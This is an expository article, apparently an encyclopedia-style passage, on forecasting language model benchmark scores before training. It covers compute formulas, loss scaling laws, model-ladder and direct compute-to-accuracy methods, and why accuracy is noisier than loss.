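# Forecasting what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained

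## What can be known about a model before it is trained

Capability forecasting is the attempt to predict how well an AI model will perform on a given test before the model exists. It mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A forecaster can extrapolate from small experimental versions of the planned model, follow the trend across released models, or ask experts. Forecasting is worthwhile because a developer settles a few important facts about a model before training begins, and one measure of the finished model follows fairly regularly from those facts, although it is rarely the measure people care about.

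### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, treated here as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, a computer uses the parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the making of such a model into stages, two of which matter most here.

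Pretraining comes first. The developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the answer to a sum. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between these techniques and testing until the model meets their specifications. So a developer can plan pretraining in advance, but the post-training recipe depends partly on how the model turns out. This complicates forecasting because, according to the same review, recent gains have come increasingly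 from post-training and from inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Three quantities describe a pretraining run: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the training compute $C$, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that developers often know the compute budget $C$ in advance, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. They add that a developer can usually train a very large model only once, and so has to choose $N$ and $D$ correctly the first time.

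The three quantities are tied together by a rule of thumb that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived by counting. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which comes to about $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, another $4N$. Multiply by the number of tokens and the result is

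$$C \approx 6ND$$

Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues put the budget at $5.76 \times 10^{23}$, so the estimate is about 2% too high. For Gopher, an older DeepMind model with the same budget but 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives $5.0 \times 10^{23}$, about an eighth too low. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing budgets that differ by factors of ten. The rule leaves out part of the computation that relates each token to the others in its context. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call that part negligible as long as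 the network is wide enough for the length of text it handles.

Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compute for these models depends on the active parameters, not the total. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 17 trillion tokens. With the active count as $N$, the formula $6ND$ gives $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Using the total instead would make the estimate about thirty times too large.

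The calculation can also start from the hardware and work out the model's size. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months using 480 chips. Those constraints led to a target of roughly 100 billion parameters with 10 billion active, and the final design has 12 billion active. Training that design on all the tokens would take about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so each chip would have to sustain nearly 400 trillion operations per second for ninety days. An outsider who knows which chips were used can check whether a claim like that is plausible.

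### The scaling law for loss

During pretraining, the developer tracks the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss for each token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero.

Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models and found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, data or compute increase, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that data was not the bottleneck. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The version most people now use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

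$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. The researcher fits the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the runs.

The formula is better used with constants other than the original ones. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fit them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their own fit is $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. These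 constants give the following results for the two DeepMind models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters $N$ | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens $D$ | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Parameter term $A/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Data term $B/D^{\beta}$ | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss $L$ | 2.000 | 1.974 |

The 2022 paper's practical discovery was that Gopher had too little data for its size, so the smaller model should have the lower loss on the same budget. Compute alone therefore does not determine the loss, and a forecaster also needs to know how the developer divides the budget between $N$ and $D$. The constants imply that the best division is around 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter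 to get a small model that is cheap to run.

If Chinchilla's compute were increased tenfold, with parameters and tokens growing in equal proportion, the formula would give a loss of 1.921, a modest improvement of about 0.05 nats.

The law's best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve of this family to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the big run had started, without using any partial results from it. The report describes the match as highly accurate and shows it on a graph, but gives no figure for the error. Developers have also committed money on the basis of such fits. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with budgets up to $10^{22}$ FLOP and extrapolated to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, a factor of 3,800. The optimal size according to the fit was 402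 billion parameters, and Meta built the model with 405 billion.

The first scaling law was smooth, but for a while it led developers to build models that were too big for their data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended scaling both equally, by a little over three. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the training schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules, and so made data look less useful than it is.

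*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Hoffmann formula describes its own data well when fitted to all of it, but that its predictions for larger held-out runs get worse as the gap in compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slope can differ between regimes. Scaling laws have a good record over limited ranges, but no theorem guarantees their forecasts.

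### From loss to a test score

People care less about a model's loss than about whether it can write working code or answer a chemistry question. Researchers measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmark accuracy is the share of those tasks that the model gets right. One widely used benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. Forecasters have to subtract this chance level when they interpret a score, so 27% is almost no evidence of ability.

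The scaling law suggested that scores like these might be predictable too. If loss falls smoothly with compute, and models with lower loss tend to do better on tests, a developer should be able to estimate roughly how well a model will score from the compute planned for its training. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI developer, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models because the general payoff is predictable. But they added that the link between loss and test scores holds on average across many tasks, and that ability on any particular task can appear abruptly.

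Gopher and Chinchilla show how loosely a model's loss is linked to its benchmark scores. Their predicted losses differ by 0.026 nats, so Chinchilla should give the correct next token a probability about 2.6% higher, in relative terms, than Gopher does. On the MMLU exam, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. Some of that gap may come from Chinchilla's different optimiser and slightly different mix of data. Still, knowing both losses to three decimals would not have been enough to predict a difference of seven or eight points.

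Post-training makes a finished model's scores even harder to predict from pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) argues that developers want to know what score a finished model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and that standard scaling laws don't answer this.

### Forecasting a run and forecasting a date

People use "forecast" for two questions that need different information. The first is how a particular planned run will score. Here the forecaster knows $N$, $D$ and $C$ at least approximately and may have small models trained on the same data.

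The other forecast is of the best score any model will have reached by a given date. Here the forecaster must also guess who will train what, how much they will spend, and which new methods will appear in the meantime. These guesses span wide ranges. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over two years, that compounds to a factor of 4 to 36, not counting any gains from buying more chips. The target is also a maximum, so a single surprisingly good model can raise it, however many others disappoint.

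Chinchilla's MMLU result shows why forecasting a model's score from its training plan should be kept separate from forecasting when the field will reach that score. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score in the field, with averages of 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla's 67.6%, published in March 2022, beat the later figure more than a year early. This suggests that the forecasters underestimated how fast the field was moving. It is very little evidence about whether someone who knew Chinchilla's parameters, tokens and compute could have predicted its score, because the forecasters had none of those numbers. A developer could also forecast a run's score to within a point but get the date badly wrong because the run started six months late.

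### What a scorable forecast must fix

The forecast "The next model will be much better at mathematics" is too vague to be proved wrong. A forecast must specify several things in advance so that someone else can score it.

A forecast has to name the benchmark and the version, and list any questions left out. One reason to leave questions out is that they have leaked into the training data. OpenAI found that parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, had slipped into GPT-4's training data, and dropped the benchmark from the results. If a forecast doesn't cover such cases, the parties will argue about them once they know the score.

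A forecast has to name the metric. Accuracy is the usual choice, but for coding tasks a forecaster might mean the share of problems solved on the first attempt or the share solved within a hundred attempts, and the two can differ greatly.

A forecast has to specify the harness, which is the software, tools and prompts the tester uses to run the model. For example, on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% with no worked examples in the prompt and 66.7% with ten.

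Forecasters have to specify either the training run or the date that their forecast is about. If they specify a run, they also have to state whether they mean the base model or the post-trained one. If they specify a date, they have to state whether a model that the developer has tested but not released will count.

Finally, it has to give a probability distribution instead of a single number. Return to the 63.4% that forecasters expected for June 2023. Chinchilla overshot it by 4.2 points, and from the average alone nobody can say whether that was an ordinary miss or an embarrassing one. If the forecasters had put 80% of their probability between 55% and 72%, the result was well within what they allowed for. If they had put it between 62% and 65%, they were badly overconfident. An invented example of a complete forecast might read: on the full MMLU test set, with five worked examples in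 the prompt and one answer per question, the post-trained model from this run will score between 70% and 79% with probability 0.8, and the median is 75%. (As a live target MMLU has little left to offer, since leading models already score above 90%.)

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 comes fairly close to this standard. Besides the loss, OpenAI predicted the model's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and registered the prediction before training finished. It fixed the run, the metric and the set of problems, and it reported that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, gave no interval around its predictions, and did not publish the model's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast.

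### Who wants these forecasts

Developers want forecasts of a model's abilities because they get one attempt at a large training run and must choose its size beforehand. OpenAI adds that having a sense of these abilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment, such as how much protection to have ready when the model is finished. Investors want to know what they are paying for. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

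Schaeffer and colleagues note that governments have an interest in forecasts for regulation, taxation, safety and estimating economic effects. A finance ministry planning for changes in employment needs to know when models will have a given capability, and it hardly matters which company builds the first one. A regulator deciding whether a company may start a particular training run needs a forecast for that run. Training compute is currently the easiest information for the regulator to get, which is one reason lawmakers have written compute thresholds into law, but knowing the compute still falls short of knowing what the model will be able to do.

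## Predicting a score from smaller training runs

A developer with the money for one enormous training run also has the money for dozens of small ones. The obvious way to forecast the big model's score is to train small versions of it, see how their scores rise with compute, and continue the curve. The procedure goes in this order:

1. The developer trains a series of small models with one recipe. The data mixture and the network design stay the same while the parameters and tokens increase.
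2. The developer runs every model on the benchmark with the same harness and records its score, and usually its loss as well.
3. The forecaster picks a formula and fits its constants to the smaller runs, holding out the largest ones.
4. The forecaster uses the formula to predict the held-out scores, compares the predictions with the real ones, and reports the error.
5. The forecaster extrapolates to the compute of the planned model and, once that model exists, reports the error there too.

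Holding out the largest runs matters because a formula with enough constants will closely fit almost any set of points. A good fit to the small runs therefore doesn't show that the formula predicts larger runs accurately.

The recipe has to stay fixed because compute is only part of what determines a score, and changing the recipe can cause much larger forecast errors than increasing compute. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula for scores based on training compute and prompt length, using variants of the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which took over five times as much compute, the formula missed by 0.2 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on common sense and 2.5 on translation. But Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scored 26 points above the formula's prediction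 on common sense, even though it had used less compute than any of the models in the fit. For Google's two larger Gemma models and a small Qwen model, the formula missed by between 1 and 10 points.

### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known early forecast of this kind is OpenAI's for GPT-4, published in March 2023. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on the coding test HumanEval by extrapolating from models trained with up to one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. HumanEval has 164 problems, and a program marks each answer by running the code. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work.

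OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a group of problems $P$, and fitted a power law in compute:

$$-\,\text{mean}_{P}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \frac{a}{C^{k}}$$

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them, and published a graph for one group of 23 problems. The forecast was very accurate for that group and almost as accurate for four of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 scored lower than predicted.

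The averaged logarithm also differs from the score people quote, which is the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem on 90% of its attempts and another on 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. A forecaster who correctly predicts the 30% can't work out the 50% from it without knowing how pass rates vary across problems.

OpenAI also reported a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from earlier models would have gotten even the direction of change wrong. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than by how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

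There is a reason to expect a power law in the logarithm of a pass rate. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives one from the scaling law for loss. To produce a correct answer, a model has to get every token right, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on token $i$ is $c_i N^{-\alpha}$, then

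$$\text{pass rate} \approx \prod_i e^{-c_i N^{-\alpha}} = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad c = \sum_i c_i$$

If an answer has 20 tokens and the average loss is 0.05 per token, the losses add up to 1, so the pass rate is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Halving the loss raises the pass rate to 61%, and halving it again raises it to 78%. If the developer also increases $N$ as a power of compute $C$, the result is a power law in $C$, like the one for GPT-4.

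The derivation assumes that the answer has one dominant correct wording and that the loss on every token falls towards zero at the same rate. The first assumption is doubtful for HumanEval, because a programming problem usually has many correct solutions. The derivation makes the formula plausible, but a forecaster still has to test it on held-out runs.

### Going through an intermediate loss

Other developers have forecast scores in two stages. They first predict the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers, which is lower when the model gives those answers a higher probability, and then convert that loss into accuracy. This is useful because a small model's accuracy may still be no better than chance while the probability it gives to the correct answers is already rising.

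Meta used this method for the 405-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It first fitted a linear relation between training compute and the loss on correct answers, using only its new small runs. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models even though they had a different data mixture and a different way of splitting text into tokens. The larger Llama 2 models had used far more compute than the small runs, so they supplied points further up the curve.

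Meta showed the result for one benchmark, a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge, where the forecast only slightly underestimated the model's score. The extrapolation was impressively long, but ARC Challenge was an easy test of the method. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% on it after post-training, and an S-shaped curve is nearly flat close to the top, so even a sizeable error in the predicted loss would probably have changed the forecast by only a point or two.

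Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a more informative test and published their prediction errors for eight benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their "ladder" consists of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used it to predict the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined.

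Their first stage uses the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with new constants for each benchmark. For MMLU, where $L$ is the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte of text, the two fitted stages are

$$L = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.00 - \frac{0.74}{1 + e^{-4.83(L - 0.62)}}$$

When the loss is high, the second formula levels off at an accuracy of 26%, about the same as random guessing. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the first formula gives a loss of 0.72, which the second converts to an accuracy of 54%. The model scored about 51%, and the researchers' own forecast was off by only 0.3 points. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from rounding. The published exponents have two decimals, and because $N$ and $D$ are so large, a change in the third decimal is enough to move the predicted accuracy by a point or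 more. Forecasts published for others to check should therefore give the constants in full.

The table shows how far the forecasts missed, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
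| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points for each model, but the error on ARC-Challenge was much larger. Meta's forecast for the same benchmark was very accurate, so one published success is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts would be inaccurate. They measured noise as the variation in the largest ladder model's results over its last ten saved versions. On tasks with a noisier loss, the second stage tended to make larger errors (a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter target). Noise was less useful for predicting the error of the complete forecast. BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, had the second-noisiest loss, and they left it out of their main eight tasks because it was noisy. Yet the complete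 forecast missed its score by only 1.8% in relative terms.

The researchers also tried the model's loss on ordinary web text as the intermediate measure. This cut the ARC-Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points and lowered the average error across the eight tasks. But it did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and the researchers recommend the task-specific loss mainly for that reason. Their advice is sensible, but they could give it only after seeing the targets' scores. A forecaster has to choose the intermediate measure beforehand, so the best error from each column is not a fair estimate of the method's error on a new forecast.

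The method also depends on how the questions are posed. The researchers measured the model's loss on the text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as its answer. The more familiar format lists the options in the prompt and asks for a letter. Small models score at chance in that format, so the ladder had no trend to fit. To forecast MMLU in the letter format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use partly trained versions of the target models. Their forecasts came within half a point, but only after the smaller target had used 50% of its training compute and the larger had used 25%. By then the developer has already made the decision that the forecast was supposed to inform.

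### A direct law from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss is unnecessary. They work at Apple, and their direct forecast uses one formula with two constants for each benchmark:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the accuracy and $C$ is the training compute. The formula has the same form as the one for GPT-4, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms, so it predicts the number people quote. The predicted accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, starting near zero and approaching 100%.

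For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first correct the accuracy for chance:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

With four answer options, a raw score of 25% becomes 0, 62.5% becomes 0.5, and 100% becomes 1. The estimate of the chance level was the average score of ten models too small to have learned anything useful. The law was fitted only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

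Their evidence comes from 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and predicted the scores of held-out runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, 0.7 on ARC-Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 3.0 on HellaSwag.

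The largest error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the models scored about 58%. On LBPP, a harder coding test, the law's prediction was off by only 1.5 points, but the score was so low that this was 13% of it.

The researchers compared their law with a more flexible formula that lets the curve bend at one point. Each was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The simple law had the lower average error, 2.0 points against 2.5, so the flexible formula's extra constants did not improve accuracy overall in this range.

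For developers who depart from 20 tokens per parameter, Krajewski and colleagues offer a second version with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

They tested it on the runs with the most compute and on those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried. The average error was 1.8 points.

These results apply to one training recipe. When the researchers trained a second series on web text alone, the law still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They used only one type of network and tested no mixture-of-experts models. They also tested only pretrained models, and post-training can change scores considerably. They reported average errors but no calibrated intervals around individual forecasts.

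### Do two stages compound errors?

Krajewski and colleagues also ran two-stage forecasts on their own data, with the same cut-off between fitted and held-out runs. The direct law's forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average, slightly better than in their list of twelve benchmarks, while those from the two versions of the two-stage method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger errors to the second stage amplifying any error in the first.

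In one variant of the ladder method, Bhagia and colleagues used an intermediate loss that also takes the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a model goes from guessing to 83% accuracy as that loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65, so a forecaster would have to predict the loss almost perfectly to make a useful prediction of the score. On ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in the predicted loss became a 19.5% error in the larger model's predicted accuracy.

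How much an error in the predicted loss affects the accuracy forecast depends on how steep the second curve is. In the main version of the ladder, an error of 0.02 can move the HellaSwag forecast by more than 4 points, but moves the CommonsenseQA forecast by less than 1. On CommonsenseQA, the first stage's prediction of the larger model's loss was off by 18.5%, yet the final accuracy forecast was still within 4.7%. A forecaster can tell from the fitted curve whether to expect errors to grow or shrink on a given benchmark.

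Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a one-step forecast, but came to the opposite conclusion. Their forecast missed by more than 30 points on average, yet it was worse than the two-stage version on only four of the eight tasks, so some of the misses must have been very large. This is probably because their one-step formula had seven constants, and they fitted it to the final scores of just 16 models. Their second stage had only four constants and about 1,400 data points, because every saved version of a partly trained model supplies a pair of loss and accuracy. The Apple law has two constants and data from many more training budgets. The two papers are therefore compatible, since a single step works when the formula is simple and there are many runs to fit it to.

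The direct law doesn't work when the small models score no better than chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise says that two-parameter laws of this kind fit when scores on the task are above chance. If none of the small models have an ability yet, an intermediate measure may be the only thing a developer can extrapolate. Some tasks follow no smooth curve, and neither method helps with those.

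### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a developer has trained two small models with the same recipe and tested them on a four-option benchmark. The first was trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP and scored 47.5%, or 0.30 after the correction for chance. The second was trained with $10^{21}$ FLOP and scored 58.75%, or 0.45 corrected.

The negative logarithms of 0.30 and 0.45 are 1.204 and 0.799, so ten times the compute multiplied this quantity by 0.663, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.178$. Under the direct law, each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor. At $10^{22}$ FLOP the quantity is 0.530, which gives a predicted corrected accuracy of $e^{-0.530} = 0.59$. At $10^{24}$ FLOP it is 0.233, which gives 0.79.

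Now suppose the second model had scored slightly lower, at 0.43.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Second reading 0.45 | Second reading 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ (measured) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $10^{21}$ (measured) | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A difference of 0.02 in one measurement has become a difference of more than 0.04 between the forecasts at $10^{24}$ FLOP. As raw scores, the two forecasts are 84% and 81%. They are much further apart on how much compute it would take to reach a corrected accuracy of 0.90. The first curve reaches it at about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the second at about $7 \times 10^{26}$, roughly eight times as much.

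A slip of 0.02 after the correction is 1.5 points of raw score on a four-option test. Bhagia and colleagues found that accuracy typically varied by 0.1 points on MMLU and 1.9 points on BoolQ over the last ten saved versions of their largest ladder model. So a slip of 1.5 points would be surprising on MMLU but ordinary on BoolQ. A real forecaster would have more than two runs, which would average out much of the noise. But extra small runs won't help if the true curve changes direction at larger scales.

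### How far the tests reach

The published forecasts differ greatly in how far they extrapolate. The table compares the compute of each target with that of the largest of the smaller runs used to forecast it.

| Forecast | Target's compute, relative to the largest small run | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval | At least 1,000 times | Very accurate on 23 problems, too high on the easiest group |
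| Llama 3 on ARC Challenge | 3,800 times in the first stage, almost 50 in the second | Slightly too low |
| Model ladder, eight benchmarks | About 80 and 200 times | Errors from 0.3 to 11.1 points |
| Direct law, twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | Average error 2.0 points, largest 5.6 |

The forecasts that extrapolate furthest have the weakest evidence. Each covers one model on one benchmark, and the company that made the forecast also chose what to publish about it. The direct law has been tested most thoroughly, but only when extrapolating by a factor of 6.7, and staying within that range would be expensive for a frontier model. A developer would need a smaller run costing about 15% as much as the real one, or $75 million for the $500 million training run mentioned earlier.

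It would therefore be wrong to assume a 2-point error when forecasting a frontier model's score. The largest held-out run in the Apple experiments used about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, from 2024, used roughly a thousand times more. The ladder experiments suggest that error grows as the gap in compute widens. Bhagia and colleagues had a relative error of 1.3% on MMLU with the full ladder, which used 3.2% of the smaller target's compute, but around 12% with a ladder that used only 0.1%. When they applied the full ladder to a 32-billion-parameter model, the errors were also larger than for the original targets.

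A short test can also miss a bend in the curve. In the worked example, suppose the law holds exactly up to $10^{22}$ FLOP, but each further factor of ten multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75 instead of 0.663. A held-out run at $10^{22}$ would match the prediction exactly, yet the corrected accuracy at $10^{24}$ would be 0.74 instead of the predicted 0.79. A more flexible formula wouldn't help, because nothing in the data would show where the bend was.

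One way to test a long forecast is to leave more of the large runs out of the fit. Krajewski and colleagues have published their losses and scores, so outsiders can try this. When the researchers moved the cut-off themselves, the direct law stayed fairly stable on most benchmarks, while the two-stage forecasts were more erratic. But the fits became unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. A backtest on their data across a thousandfold increase in compute would have to rely on runs below about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and models that small often still score near chance.

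## Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

In the ladder experiments, the forecasts for the larger model were off by 0.3 points on one multiple-choice benchmark and by 11.1 on another. Such scores are hard to predict partly because of how they are calculated from a model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed this calculation step by step.

### From log-probability to accuracy

On most multiple-choice benchmarks, a testing program marks each question in four steps:

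1. The program takes the log-probability of the correct option, which is the loss on that option with the sign reversed.
2. It converts this into an ordinary probability, $p_{\text{correct}}$, measured against everything else the model could have written.
3. It divides by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct option's share:

$$s_{\text{correct}} = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{\sum_i p_i}$$

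4. It marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

A scaling law for the loss on correct answers contains no information about the wrong options, which enter the calculation only when the program divides the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −3.91 | −3.22 |
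| Probability of the correct answer | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Probability of each other wrong answer | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Correct answer's share | 44% | 42% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model is twice as likely as the smaller one to produce the correct answer, so its loss on that answer is 0.69 nats lower. But it is also three times as likely to produce one particular wrong answer, and it gets no credit for the question.

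Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much of the relationship between compute and performance remains after each step. They tested five families of open models, ranging from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between training compute and the model's result at each step. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always went with a better result.

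On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting the log-probability to a probability keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlations didn't change. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

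Replacing accuracy with the Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the options' shares and the ideal answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. It varies continuously, but it also depends on the wrong options. In the invented example, it worsens from 0.44 to 0.57.

Some of the drop at the final step is unavoidable. Even if the models in a family switch cleanly from wrong to right at some level of compute, the rank correlation is at most about 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the switch falls among the middle half of the models. This doesn't explain the earlier fall from 90% to 40%, because the shares are continuous at that stage.

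It is less clear how much these reversals matter for a whole benchmark, which averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that they don't average out, because moving probability between two wrong options affects the mark only if one of them can compete with the correct answer. This is convincing where many questions have the same kind of tempting wrong answer, since larger models may become more likely to choose it on all of them at once. If the reversals are unrelated, most should cancel. A total score can therefore be predictable even when the marks on single questions are not, and the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues missed the total on ARC-Challenge by only 0.7 points.

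Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, so this might work. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers did not test whether the trends could be extrapolated.

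### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

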